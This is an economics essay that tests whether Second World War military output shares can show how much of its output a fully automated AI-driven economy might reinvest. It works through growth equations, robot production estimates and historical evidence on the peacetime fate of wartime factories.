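# Wartime Output Shares as a Precedent for Reinvestment in an Automated Economy: Where the Comparison Fails

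## The wartime precedent and what it is used to show

During the Second World War, the governments of the main industrial powers used a very large part of their countries' output to fight. Car makers built tanks and aircraft, and millions of people left civilian jobs for the armed forces or munitions plants. Economists use the term mobilization for this shift of workers, factories and materials from civilian to military use. They usually measure it by the wartime share, the fraction of national output that goes to military use during a war.

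Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, puts the peak military share of national income at 42 to 45 per cent in the United States (depending on the prices used), 55 per cent in Britain, 61 per cent in the Soviet Union, 70 per cent in Germany and 76 per cent in Japan. Italy's share never exceeded 23 per cent. The shift could also be very quick. The Soviet Union moved 44 per cent of its output from civilian to military use between 1940 and 1942, Britain moved 38 per cent between 1939 and 1941, and the United States moved a little over 30 per cent between 1941 and 1943.

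Some people who write about advanced AI have returned to this episode because of a question about growth. If machines could do all the work that people now do, how quickly could an economy turn its output into more machines, and how much of its output could it devote to them? The war looks like a test of something similar.

### Growth when machines make the machines

Capital means produced things, such as factories, power plants, chips and robots, that help to produce more. In a self-expanding automated economy, machines do all the necessary work, so output can become new capacity without new human workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes an array of factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The array can reproduce as a whole, even if no single robot in it can build a copy of itself.

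The growth rate of such an economy follows from simple bookkeeping. Say that one unit of capital yields q units of output a year, a number known as capital productivity. A capital stock K then yields output Y = qK. The owners of the economy put some fraction s of that output into replacing or adding to capital. This is the investment share, or reinvestment share, and it adds sqK to the stock each year. Meanwhile a fraction d of the stock wears out (depreciation), which takes away dK. The stock therefore gains (sq − d)K a year, and dividing by K gives its growth rate:

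g = sq − d

Output is proportional to capital here, so output grows at the same rate, and if technology does not change the rate stays constant.

Growth depends heavily on s, as a rough calculation shows. According to Forethought, American manufacturing in 2022 produced about $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital, so q is near one half. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), a technical study of maximum growth rates, puts depreciation at 10 to 20 per cent a year for equipment and 2 to 4 per cent for buildings. With q = 0.5 and d = 0.1, an economy that reinvests 20 per cent of its output only replaces what wears out and does not grow. With the same machines, an economy that reinvests 50 per cent grows by 15 per cent a year and doubles in under five years. At 80 per cent it grows by 30 per cent a year and doubles in a little over two. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to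 a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model. In that model, whether automation finances its own expansion depends on the pattern of saving and investment, and no particular level of technology guarantees it.

People can consume whatever the owners do not reinvest, so the consumption share is 1 − s. This share differs from the consumption level, which is the amount people actually get. If an economy reinvests half of its output and doubles every five years, its consumption also doubles every five years, while the consumption share stays at half. When an economy raises s, the consumption share falls at once, but the level can later rise above what it would otherwise have been.

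Present-day economies reinvest far less than half of their output. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, explains why in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. More factories would be of little use because there would be nobody to staff them. Today's economies are labour-limited because their machines need human workers, so each added machine yields less than the last. In the growth equation, q falls as capital accumulates around a fixed workforce, until sq is no bigger than d and more saving produces no further growth.

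The American figures fit this description. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, the sequel to the technical study, puts gross private investment at about 18 per cent of GDP, with about 13 per cent of GDP going into physical capital such as structures, equipment and housing. The four-fifths share is not fixed, though. China has invested more than 40 per cent of its GDP for two decades.

Full automation would remove the reason Binder gives for the low investment share, but we could not infer the new share from that alone. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, but the one-half share is an assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows that owners might not reinvest all their income from robots, but adds that such high returns would attract large amounts of outside capital to robot production. That seems right while robots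 are a small industry in a large economy. Once the automated sector makes up most of the economy, little outside capital remains, and the growth rate depends on how much of total output people are willing to reinvest.

### What AI writers take from the war

Most appeals to the war in this literature concern speed. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas inform much of the later writing, made an early one in 2023 on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*). He said that the robot industry makes hundreds of thousands of machines a year, while the car industry makes over 60 million cars. If car makers switched to building the same mass of robots, he said, they could make a billion human-sized ones a year. His evidence that such a switch is possible was the conversion of American civilian industry in the Second World War, which took several years and had no superhuman intelligence to manage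 it.

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, starts his estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) from the fact that car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years. The world produces about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If half of the car industry's capacity by weight survives the conversion, it could make some 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion, and it could perhaps reach that rate in under five years. He thinks growth would take far longer without the car factories, because going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion requires about 17 doublings, and Tesla's car output only roughly doubled each year in its good years. He adds that some other input, such as a particular sensor, might limit production instead.

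The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied with his own wartime figure. As he understood it, combat aircraft production rose about tenfold in a year or two early in the war and then roughly doubled each year. He made what he called a wild guess that a human-run economy treating robots as the key to victory could go from making 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years. The aircraft record does not support growth that fast. Reaching a billion would require a tenfold rise every year, while two tenfold years followed by three doublings would give only 8 million. Harrison reports that American factories made 24,900 combat aircraft in 1942, 54,100 in 1943 and 74,100 in 1944, so output more than doubled in 1943 and then grew by just over a third in 1944. Todd agreed that the war had not quite produced five tenfold years in a row.

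The most careful use of the comparison is *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. It collects cases in which a sudden shock forced up the output of complicated goods, and compares how fast production grew before and after the shock. Growth is expressed as an annual multiplier, so 2 means that output doubles each year. The last column here divides the later multiplier by the earlier one.

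| Case | Before the shock, per year | After the shock, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, world, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |
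| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a shock speeds up production growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. This range excludes the two extremes, synthetic rubber (an industry that started from almost nothing) and drones. If present trends sped up by the same factor, production of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

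Denain and Rivière forecast far fewer humanoid robots than Todd's billion. If a shock came at the end of 2027, they think 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Three years is less time than Todd allows, but much of the gap comes from the limited supply of parts. Each joint of a humanoid needs a reducer, a precision gearbox between motor and limb, and current production of suitable reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of them were used for that purpose. An estimate by weight cannot account for this limit. However, Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the whole expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that help build robots, the defining feature of a self-expanding economy.

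They also acknowledge limits to their cases. Demand for robots that could replace most manual labour might be far larger than demand for anything in the table, which would make the wartime rates too low. But wartime governments had the authority to redirect whole industries, and a market boom would happen without that authority. They leave open which matters more.

None of these arguments depends on diverting a large share of national output. Shulman puts the car industry at two or three per cent of the economy, so converting every car factory on Earth would divert about that much. He reaches a share that begins to resemble wartime mobilization, roughly a third of the present economy, only when he imagines a robot industry ten times the size of today's car industry. He does not use the war to show that anyone would keep spending at that level.

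### Arguments from shares of output

Explicit arguments from wartime output shares to the reinvestment share of an automated economy are hard to find, though several writers come close to making one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes close to this comparison in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that AI investment of $1 trillion a year, about 3 per cent of American GDP, would be dramatic but not unheard of. His precedents include borrowing during the Second World War, when Britain and Japan borrowed more than 100 per cent of their GDP and the United States more than 60 per cent.

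These figures measure debt built up over several years, whereas s in the growth equation is a fraction of each year's output. Borrowing also leaves out whatever a government pays for with taxes. For the United States, Harrison's yearly shares for 1941 to 1944 add up to about 126 per cent of one year's income. Jaworski and Fishback (2014), in *World War II*, report that new taxes covered nearly half of the spending, which leaves borrowing of somewhat over 60 per cent, close to Aschenbrenner's figure. His figure is therefore sound, but it reflects how Washington paid for the war. He is defending 3 per cent of GDP, so he does not need to claim that an economy could reinvest half.

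Other writers use national projects, including the Second World War, to give a sense of the scale of present spending. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* compares the yearly cost of a national AI project with NASA's budget in the Apollo years, as a fraction of GDP, though Apollo was a single programme rather than a whole economy. *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, an investor's blog post from 2025, lists AI infrastructure beside the Second World War and other large undertakings. Epsilon Theory's *World War AI* (2025) makes the same comparison to warn about what such a build-out could do to ordinary people's lives.

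*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* comes closest to the missing argument when it says that a military buildup or a geopolitical race would drive very high savings rates, because rival powers could outgrow one another within a few years. It bases this link between conflict and a high s on the incentives of competing states and cites no wartime figures. It also says there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in an economy changing so fast.

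So the argument from shares comes mostly from readers. It is easy to make because fast-growth estimates need a high value for s, and rich countries at war came to devote half their output to a single purpose within a few years.

### Three separate inferences

The appeal to the war can support three claims, and they need different evidence.

One use of the wartime precedent is to show that factories can convert quickly. The wartime record supports this well, and so does some peacetime experience. Ford's Louisville plant went from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months, according to Denain and Rivière. The wartime rates partly reflect governments' power to direct materials and close off civilian production. Conversion speed also depends on the product, because a robot needs parts that a car does not. It does not depend on what happened to the tanks after they left the factory, or on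 how long the war lasted once there was time to retool.

Harrison's figures are direct evidence for a bigger claim, that a country can divert a large share of its output away from consumption. They also show that war alone does not bring this about, since Italy was fighting too and its share got no higher than 23 per cent. An automated economy at peace would need a reason other than war to hold consumption down, so the differences that matter here are why people accepted the sacrifice and how far governments forced it on them. Another difference favours the automated economy. By 1944 the five great powers still fighting had more than 43 million people in uniform who were lost to civilian work, and an economy of machines would have no such drain.

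The most important claim for growth is that a large share can be sustained. In the equation, growth compounds only while s stays high, and forecasts of an automated economy many times larger depend on s staying high through repeated doublings. Every difference between the wartime and automated economies bears on this claim. The war lasted six years, and consent and compulsion that hold for that long may not hold for thirty. The use of the output may matter most, and it could make a high share easier to sustain than it was in wartime. A shell is used up when fired, whereas a machine adds to next year's output, so people in a reinvesting economy might see their consumption rise even while its share of output stayed low.

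## What happens to the diverted output: used up or compounded

The bookkeeping behind the growth equation makes the difference between a shell and a machine exact. Each year an economy divides its output Y among consumption C, investment I and munitions M:

Y = C + I + M

The capital stock changes over the year by I − dK, which does not include munitions. Doubling a government's output of shells therefore has no effect on next year's capital.

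Munitions may save the country, but they produce no further output. In a fully automated economy, an extra unit of investment returns q − d units of output a year after depreciation, so it recovers the output invested in 1/(q − d) years.

### The same sacrifice in three economies

Suppose, for illustration, that output is 100 a year, with q = 0.8 and d = 0.1. The capital stock is then 100/0.8 = 125, and replacing what wears out takes 12.5 a year. With no war and no growth, people consume the other 87.5. Suppose they then give up 40 a year, slightly less than the American wartime share at its peak, and consumption falls to 47.5.

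In a war, the 40 goes to munitions. The country still replaces its worn-out capital, so capital stays at 125 and output at 100. After five years people have gone without 200 of consumption, and 200 of munitions are gone. Consumption can return to 87.5 when the fighting stops, but it cannot go higher, and nothing makes up for the 200. (Real governments also paid for some plants and research that outlived the war, which the example leaves out.)

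In an automated economy, the owners put the same 40 into new machines, on top of the 12.5 for replacement. Investment is 52.5 out of 100, so s = 0.525, and the growth equation gives

g = 0.525 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.32

This rate compounds continuously, which assumes that new capital adds to output as soon as it is made. If the owners hold s at 0.525, output after t years is 100 × e^(0.32t), or about 495 after five years. If each year's new machines started work only at the end of the year, output after five years would be about 401.

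Output compounds only because the owners reinvest a constant share of it, about half, rather than a constant amount. As output grows, their investment rises from 52.5 a year to about 260 a year by the end of the fifth year. If they instead added a fixed 40 of new capital every year, output would rise by 32 a year and reach only 260 by then.

A labour-limited economy gets much less from the same rise in s. If output depends on capital with an exponent of one third, Y = 20 × K^(1/3), a capital stock of 125 again yields 100. With a fixed workforce, doubling the capital raises output by only 26 per cent. Capital grows until investment only replaces wear, which happens when sY = dK, or K = (s/d)Y. Raising s from 0.125 to 0.525 therefore raises the long-run ratio of capital to output from 1.25 to 5.25, a factor of 4.2. Substituting K = (s/d)Y into the production function makes long-run output proportional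 to the square root of s, so output rises by a factor of about 2.05. It reaches 138 after five years and approaches its limit of 205 over several decades.

| Illustrative example | War | Automated reinvestment | Labour-limited reinvestment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption before the change | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Consumption just after it | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Output after five years | 100 | about 495 | about 138 |
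| Consumption after five years | 47.5 | about 235 | about 66 |
| Consumption regains 87.5 | when the war ends | after about 1.9 years | after about 21 years |
| Cumulative loss repaid | never | after about 3.5 years | after about 63 years |
| Lasting growth rate | 0 | 0.32 a year | 0 |

### When reinvestment pays for itself

In the automated case, consumption is always 47.5 per cent of output, so it starts at 47.5 and grows at the same rate as everything else. It regains its old level when

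47.5 × e^(0.32t) = 87.5

which gives t = ln(1.842)/0.32, or about 1.9 years. By then people have gone without a total of about 42, roughly half a year of ordinary consumption. That is the deepest the loss gets, because from then on they consume more each year than they would have done.

They have recovered the whole loss at the time T when their total consumption since the start equals what they would have had at 87.5 a year:

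47.5 × (e^(0.32T) − 1)/0.32 = 87.5 × T

Both sides come to about 306 when T is 3.5 years. If the owners stopped expanding after five years and only replaced worn-out machines, consumption could jump to about 433, nearly five times the original level.

The labour-limited economy also recovers the lost consumption eventually, but many of the people who gave it up would be dead by then. Its consumption settles at about 97, only 11 per cent above where it began, so it takes roughly four decades of small gains to make up for two decades of losses.

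These dates depend heavily on q, and nobody has measured q in an automated economy. Latham-Proença's technical note *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026) uses the same growth equation. He writes that he has no credible estimate of q for a capital stock made up of robots, data centres, power systems, mines and everything else needed to reproduce them. He borrows a growth rate of 18 per cent a year from a 2024 model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who assume q = 0.5 and depreciation of d = 0.1 and arrive at an investment share of 56 per cent. He points out that a share of only 25 per cent would give the same growth if q were 0.92 and d were 0.05. So we cannot tell from a forecast of fast growth alone how much people would have to give up for it.

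If we rerun the example with q = 0.5, replacement takes 20 a year and consumption starts at 80. Giving up 40 of that consumption then produces a growth rate of 0.2 a year. Consumption returns to 80 after about 3.5 years, and later gains offset the cumulative loss after about 6.3 years, slightly longer than the Second World War lasted.

The calculation also values consumption next year the same as consumption today, and assumes that the people who consume less own the machines and that the economy can make consumer goods as easily as it makes machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models of full automation, consider a case in which machines can build machines without human help but consumer goods still need human workers. If extra capital cannot make up for a shortage of those workers, consumption grows only as fast as technology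 makes them more productive. Capital could then compound at 0.32 a year while people waited far longer than 3.5 years to recover the consumption they gave up.

### Which way the difference cuts

At its wartime peak, Britain devoted more than half of its national income to a purpose that promised no material return. A population asked for a similar share in a fully automated economy could expect its old standard of living back within a few years and a much higher one after that. Reinvestment is therefore much easier to justify on material grounds than war spending, which gives some support to using the war as a precedent. But people did not accept wartime austerity for material gain, so their willingness then is uncertain evidence of what they would accept for the sake of future consumption.

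But the same difference means that the wartime record contains no observations of compounding. Munitions output grew very fast for a while because governments moved existing resources into it, and growth of that kind slows once there is little left to move, as it did in American aircraft production in 1944. In the automated example, output keeps growing at 0.32 a year with s fixed at 0.525 because the diverted output itself produces more, whereas bombers built in 1943 did not help to build those of 1944. We therefore cannot use the growth rate of a wartime industry as an estimate of g.

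A government of the 1940s that put half of its output into factories for thirty years would have run into the labour limit, as in the right-hand column of the table. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, estimates that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, and suggests that good substitutes for nearly all human workers could let the whole economy double every month or so. That is about twenty-five times as fast as in the example, where output doubles every 2.2 years. No historical record can settle which rate is closer to the truth, so any estimate of g has to come from calculation.

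### Binder's maximum growth rate

Binder's estimate of how fast an automated economy could compound is the most detailed and the best available. It uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. American military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union, and it owes much of its development to such questions about mobilization.

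In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder assembles data on 398 American industries, mostly from 2017. For each dollar of an industry's yearly output, the data give the goods it uses up (A), the stock of equipment and buildings it needs (B), and the part of that stock it must replace each year (D). A, B and D are tables with a row for each kind of good and a column for each industry. Let x be the list of every industry's output. If people consume nothing and all industries grow at the same rate g, then output must exactly cover inputs, replacement and new capital:

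x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The von Neumann growth rate is the highest g that any mix of industries can sustain. It is named after John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it. With a single industry, the equation reduces to g = q − d, which is the growth equation with s = 1. The illustrative economy above therefore has a maximum growth rate of 0.7 a year, at which it would double in about a year.

Binder first assumes that labour is free, then adds the cost of replacing it. A humanoid robot body costs $30,000 in his central case, and computing costs depend on an estimate of how much processing would match a human brain. He doubles the capital that mining needs, to allow for poorer ores and a move away from fossil fuels. He also assumes that new equipment takes a month to become useful and new buildings six months. He repeats the calculation for different working hours, including an "emergency"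 level at which plants run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilization, and stop only for maintenance and similar needs.

| Maximum growth rate per year, with each item added in turn | Plants run as they do today | Emergency running | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
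| Delays before capital is useful | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

In the bottom row, the economy doubles in about 18 months if plants run as they do today, 14 months with emergency running and 9 months if they never stop. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between emergency and non-stop running, which is why he says in summary that output could double roughly every year. The cost of the robots matters surprisingly little. Even if robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the growth rate with emergency running would be 0.46 before the allowances for mining and delays, a doubling time of a year and a half.

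Other countries' tables give broadly similar results. Across 16 rich countries with usable data, the free-labour rate with plants running as they do today ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. Binder excludes Ireland and Britain because their figures look unreliable. Forethought separately estimated that fully automated factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. That agreement is some reassurance about the arithmetic, but both estimates assume that machines can do all the work.

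These rates all assume an economy that consumes nothing. Binder's doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half of its output is exactly twice a maximum-growth doubling time of ten months, so he appears to mean half of what is left after replacing worn-out capital. The investment share s also includes replacement, which makes a modest difference. In the illustrative economy, growing at 0.35, half the maximum rate of 0.7, requires s to be about 56 per cent rather than 50.

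An economy growing at the maximum rate would also produce a very different mix of goods from today's. Construction would make up about a fifth of output, compared with under 5 per cent in the United States today, and machinery 17 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent. Businesses that make restaurant meals cannot immediately switch to making machine tools, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds that the changeover takes several years. The worked example leaves out this changeover by treating output as a single good that people can either consume or install, so its break-even dates are too early for an economy that starts out like ours.

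### Assumptions and objections

Binder assumes full automation but otherwise holds technology fixed, which he regards as conservative. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* relaxes the fixed-technology assumption a little by letting producers use any existing or past method that suits a world of cheap machine labour. For example, offices and other facilities for human workers disappear, and factories buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner. The central estimate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. American tables going back to 1947 also support a higher rate. The free-labour growth rate has more than halved since then, because manufacturers replaced workers with machinery and so needed more capital for each unit of output. Some of the older methods would be the better choice once machine labour is cheap. These adjustments are less secure than the original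 calculation, because they depend on judging how much cheaper manufacturers could make equipment and which goods from 1947 are comparable with modern ones.

Limits on natural resources would slow compounding. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the world has already extracted about half of its recoverable oil, and building a capital stock five times the present size would require more oil than remains. With emergency running and no delays, a fully electric economy would grow at 0.45 a year using solar power and batteries or 0.50 using nuclear power, compared with 0.79 if fossil fuels stayed as cheap as they are now. Metals are a much smaller constraint because iron is abundant and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

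Economists often generalise the resource objection, arguing that if anything essential is in fixed supply, returns to capital must diminish even if production needs no human workers. Trammell and Korinek accept the logic but doubt that it would matter soon. Natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income today, and humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight. If land and resources have a 5 per cent share, the exponent on capital is 0.95, compared with one third in the labour-limited economy. In the worked example, g would then fall from 0.32 to about 0.27 once capital had grown tenfold, and to about 0.20 once it had grown a thousandfold. A resource with no substitute would stop growth much more abruptly.

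Delays do more harm as growth speeds up, because capital tied up in an unfinished factory could otherwise have been producing more capital. If new machines in the worked example took a year to come into use, g would fall from 0.32 to about 0.23. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* shows that when the delay is as long as the doubling time, the delay largely determines the growth rate, and better machines add little to it.

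Computer chips may be the hardest case. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* notes that only one company makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, each weighing 180 tons and costing about $300 million. Manufacturers also have to run real silicon wafers through thousands of steps to find out why chips fail, and intelligence alone cannot replace these trials. Binder's test with tenfold costs shows that expensive chips would not prevent fast growth, but it does not cover a chip supply that grows slowly at any price. His tables treat electronics much like any other industry, so they could easily miss such a shortage in the early years.

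Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. This holds if people can readily move into the remaining work. The tasks that matter are in mining, construction and manufacturing, since an economy can build machines quickly without automating childcare.

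The economy in these calculations has never existed, and Binder's figure is a maximum, not a forecast. In 2026, Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, and wrote that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little information about how likely it is. This criticism applies especially to the investment share, s. Production data can help estimate q and d, because those depend on how factories work, but they provide almost no evidence about s in an economy without human labour. Binder argues that competition between countries and companies would lead owners to reinvest most of their output, which is a claim about how people would behave.

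## What wartime investment left behind

The American government and its contractors built factories during the war, and some were still running decades later. The worked example assumed that war spending leaves nothing behind, which is true of shells but not of these factories. How well the war serves as a precedent for reinvestment depends partly on how much of the spending became capital and how much of that capital was useful after the war.

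Jaworski and Yang (2025), in *Did War Mobilization Cause Aggregate and Regional Growth?*, value the wartime expansion of American industrial facilities at about $26 billion, of which the federal government financed more than 65 per cent. The country also produced more than $180 billion of military goods, so facilities made up about one-eighth of the combined total. According to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946), planners in February 1942 expected soldiers' pay and subsistence to add about a sixth to the cost of munitions and war construction. If that ratio held for the whole war, including pay and subsistence lowers the facilities' share to about 11 per cent.

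Official statistics give a much larger figure for investment because they count weapons as capital. In the US Commerce Department's national accounts, gross government investment in national defence comes to $128.7 billion for 1941 to 1945. Only $23.9 billion of that went on structures, including $13.9 billion for bases and other military facilities and $8.6 billion for industrial buildings. The other $105 billion or so bought equipment, chiefly aircraft, ships, tanks and guns. A bomber can be counted as capital because it lasts for years, but unlike a lathe, it does not raise later output.

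Figures for private business had the opposite fault, because they left out factories that the government owned and private firms operated. In 1969 the economist Robert Gordon put the missing investment at $45 billion, in 1958 prices, for the years 1940 to 1965, with more than 60 per cent of it from 1940 to 1945. Commerce Department estimates from 1970 include these plants. Between 1940 and 1945, privately owned business capital fell from $192 billion to $182 billion, while government-owned plant operated by private firms rose from under $1 billion to $50 billion. The total grew by 20 per cent, or just under 4 per cent a year. In the automated example, capital grew about fivefold over the same length of time.

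Even 20 per cent is probably too high. Firms ran their machines for two or three shifts a day. *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, by the economic historian Alexander Field (2018), cites Robert Higgs's argument that normal depreciation allowances understated the wear and could not pay for repairs once prices rose after the war. The total also values government factories at what they cost, whether or not they had a peacetime use.

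### The fate of the factories

Jaworski and Yang report three widely differing estimates of how much of the new plant could serve peacetime production. In 1946 a federal agency, the Smaller War Plants Corporation, thought that three-fourths of the value could be kept. The historian Gerald White, using information from the agency that owned many of the plants, estimated 15 per cent. Paul Koistinen, another historian, thought a quarter to a third of the $26 billion was more realistic.

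Sale prices give a rough indication of what the wartime plants were worth in peacetime. Garin and Rothbaum (2024), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development*, found 18 large government plants that private firms had bought by early 1947, at an average of about 40 per cent of what they cost to build. Critics called such sales giveaways, and there was often only one bidder. Field thinks the prices were generally reasonable because the plants did not suit peacetime business. Some were meant to last only a few years. Military planners had scattered the plants around the country, and spaced out the buildings within aircraft plants, to limit damage from air raids. Ford ran the $95 million Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan during the war but declined to buy it afterwards. General Motors eventually took it over and operated it until 2010.

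A price of 40 per cent makes White's figure look low for the plants that found buyers. But these sales leave out factories that nobody could convert, such as ordnance works, most of which the government kept. Koistinen's range therefore seems reasonable for the stock as a whole. On his estimate, plant with a peacetime use made up only 3 to 4 per cent of combined US spending on plant and munitions. If we count a quarter to a third of the government-owned factories in the capital figures above, business capital useful in peacetime grew by 1 to 3 per cent between 1940 and 1945. Counting three-fourths of them gives growth of 14 per cent, and counting 15 per cent gives a slight decline.

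The tools fared worse than the buildings. American firms made about 7,000 machine tools a year in the Depression and 185,000 in 1941. Mass production of tanks and aircraft relied overwhelmingly on single-purpose tools, and manufacturers scrapped most of these, along with their jigs and frames, when they returned to civilian work. Field's clearest exceptions are in materials and fuel. Aluminium capacity rose sevenfold between 1939 and 1943, a synthetic rubber industry grew up almost from scratch, and two new pipelines carried oil and petrol from Texas to the East Coast. Many industries could use these products, so demand for them continued after the war.

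The country also built less public infrastructure and private housing in those years. Public infrastructure such as roads, bridges and water systems grew by 4.17 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941, but by 0.15 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948. Private housing starts fell from 533,200 in 1941 to 114,600 in 1944.

### What people learned from war production

Gordon argued in a 2016 book that wartime manufacturers learned to produce more efficiently and that people do not forget such lessons, so the knowledge can survive when factories close. Field disagrees. Two other studies look for lasting or local gains that national figures could miss. Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2023) uses monthly records from aircraft plants, and Gross and Sampat's *America, Jump-started* (2020) examines inventions that came out of wartime research contracts.

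| Study | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Manufacturing productivity growth, 1941–48 and 1929–41 | −0.55% a year, against +3.25% |
| Ilzetzki | 61 plants making 83 aircraft models, as military needs shifted | Productivity up by a third of a per cent for each extra 1% of demand |
| Garin and Rothbaum | 90 counties that got a large government plant and 1,400 that did not | 30% more manufacturing jobs by 1970 |
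| Jaworski and Yang | A model of the US economy with and without the new war plants | National welfare 0.58% higher |
| Gross and Sampat | All inventions funded by the wartime research office | Technology clusters that lasted until at least the 1970s |

Field's measure is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital cannot explain. He gives labour a weight of 0.7 and capital 0.3. Between 1941 and 1948, manufacturing output grew by 1.98 per cent a year, hours of labour by 1.94 per cent and capital by 3.90 per cent, so productivity growth was

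1.98 − 0.7 × 1.94 − 0.3 × 3.90 = −0.55 per cent a year

The same figures imply that output per unit of capital, which corresponds to q in the growth equation, fell by about an eighth over the seven years. Adding the government plants that Gordon found would raise capital growth and worsen the productivity record.

Gordon estimates that productivity across the whole economy grew by about 3.4 per cent a year in the 1940s, but he starts from 1940, when unemployment was still close to 15 per cent, so some of that growth is recovery from the Depression. Field starts from 1941 and calculates that the rate was at most 2.63 per cent, or 1.29 per cent with an older measure of output. Productivity in the whole economy did rise, but mostly in shops, railways and utilities, which had received little new capital during the war. These figures don't show what would have happened without a war. Manufacturing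 productivity grew slowly for decades afterwards, at 1.49 per cent a year from 1949 to 1973, so something else may have been holding it back. Still, the figures don't show the improvement we would expect if munitions production had greatly helped American manufacturing.

The aircraft plants Ilzetzki studied became much more productive. Older studies showed that the plants with the most experience needed the fewest hours per plane, but the government also gave more orders to plants it expected to perform well. To isolate the effect of demand, he uses shifts in military strategy. When commanders wanted more fighters and fewer bombers, for example, orders rose at fighter plants for reasons unrelated to how well each was run. Extra demand still raised productivity, and the gain over the following year was 60 to 100 per cent larger in plants that had started the war close to full capacity. Managers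 at these plants replaced near-handmade production with assembly lines, sent more work to subcontractors and tried to keep workers from staying home or quitting.

Field accepts that gains of this kind were large but argues that demand for the products disappeared after the war. Transport equipment other than cars, mainly ships and aircraft, rose from 2.2 per cent of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7 per cent in 1944, then fell to 2.7 per cent by 1948. American industry built 18,482 B-24 bombers during the war but only 742 B-52s in that bomber's entire production run, so skill at mass-producing identical bombers was of little further use. In an automated economy, demand for robots might last much longer, and pressure on capacity could then raise q as it did in the aircraft plants. But a factory can move from handwork to an assembly line only once, and machines have no absenteeism to reduce.

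The local evidence looks more favourable to wartime investment. Garin and Rothbaum compare counties of similar size outside the main industrial centres, where the location of plants depended largely on security concerns and what land happened to be available. By 1970 the counties with plants costing $10 million or more had 20 per cent more people, family incomes 7 to 8 per cent higher, and more manufacturing jobs. Men born there between 1922 and 1940 earned about 2.5 per cent more as adults, a gain that came from those who stayed in their home county. Plants costing between $1 million and $10 million had no detectable effect.

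Part of the explanation is that a factory site keeps its value after the first machines wear out. It already has road and rail links, electric power and local approval, so it made sense for private owners to keep reinvesting there. That is a lasting return, but Garin and Rothbaum point out that the same firms might otherwise have built factories elsewhere. If so, the war moved industry around without adding much to it. Assuming that a war plant raised local productivity by about 10 per cent, Jaworski and Yang estimate a national welfare gain of just 0.58 per cent, and they describe the largest likely effect as modest. Their model leaves out investment in physical capital, so it could not show any compounding through capital.

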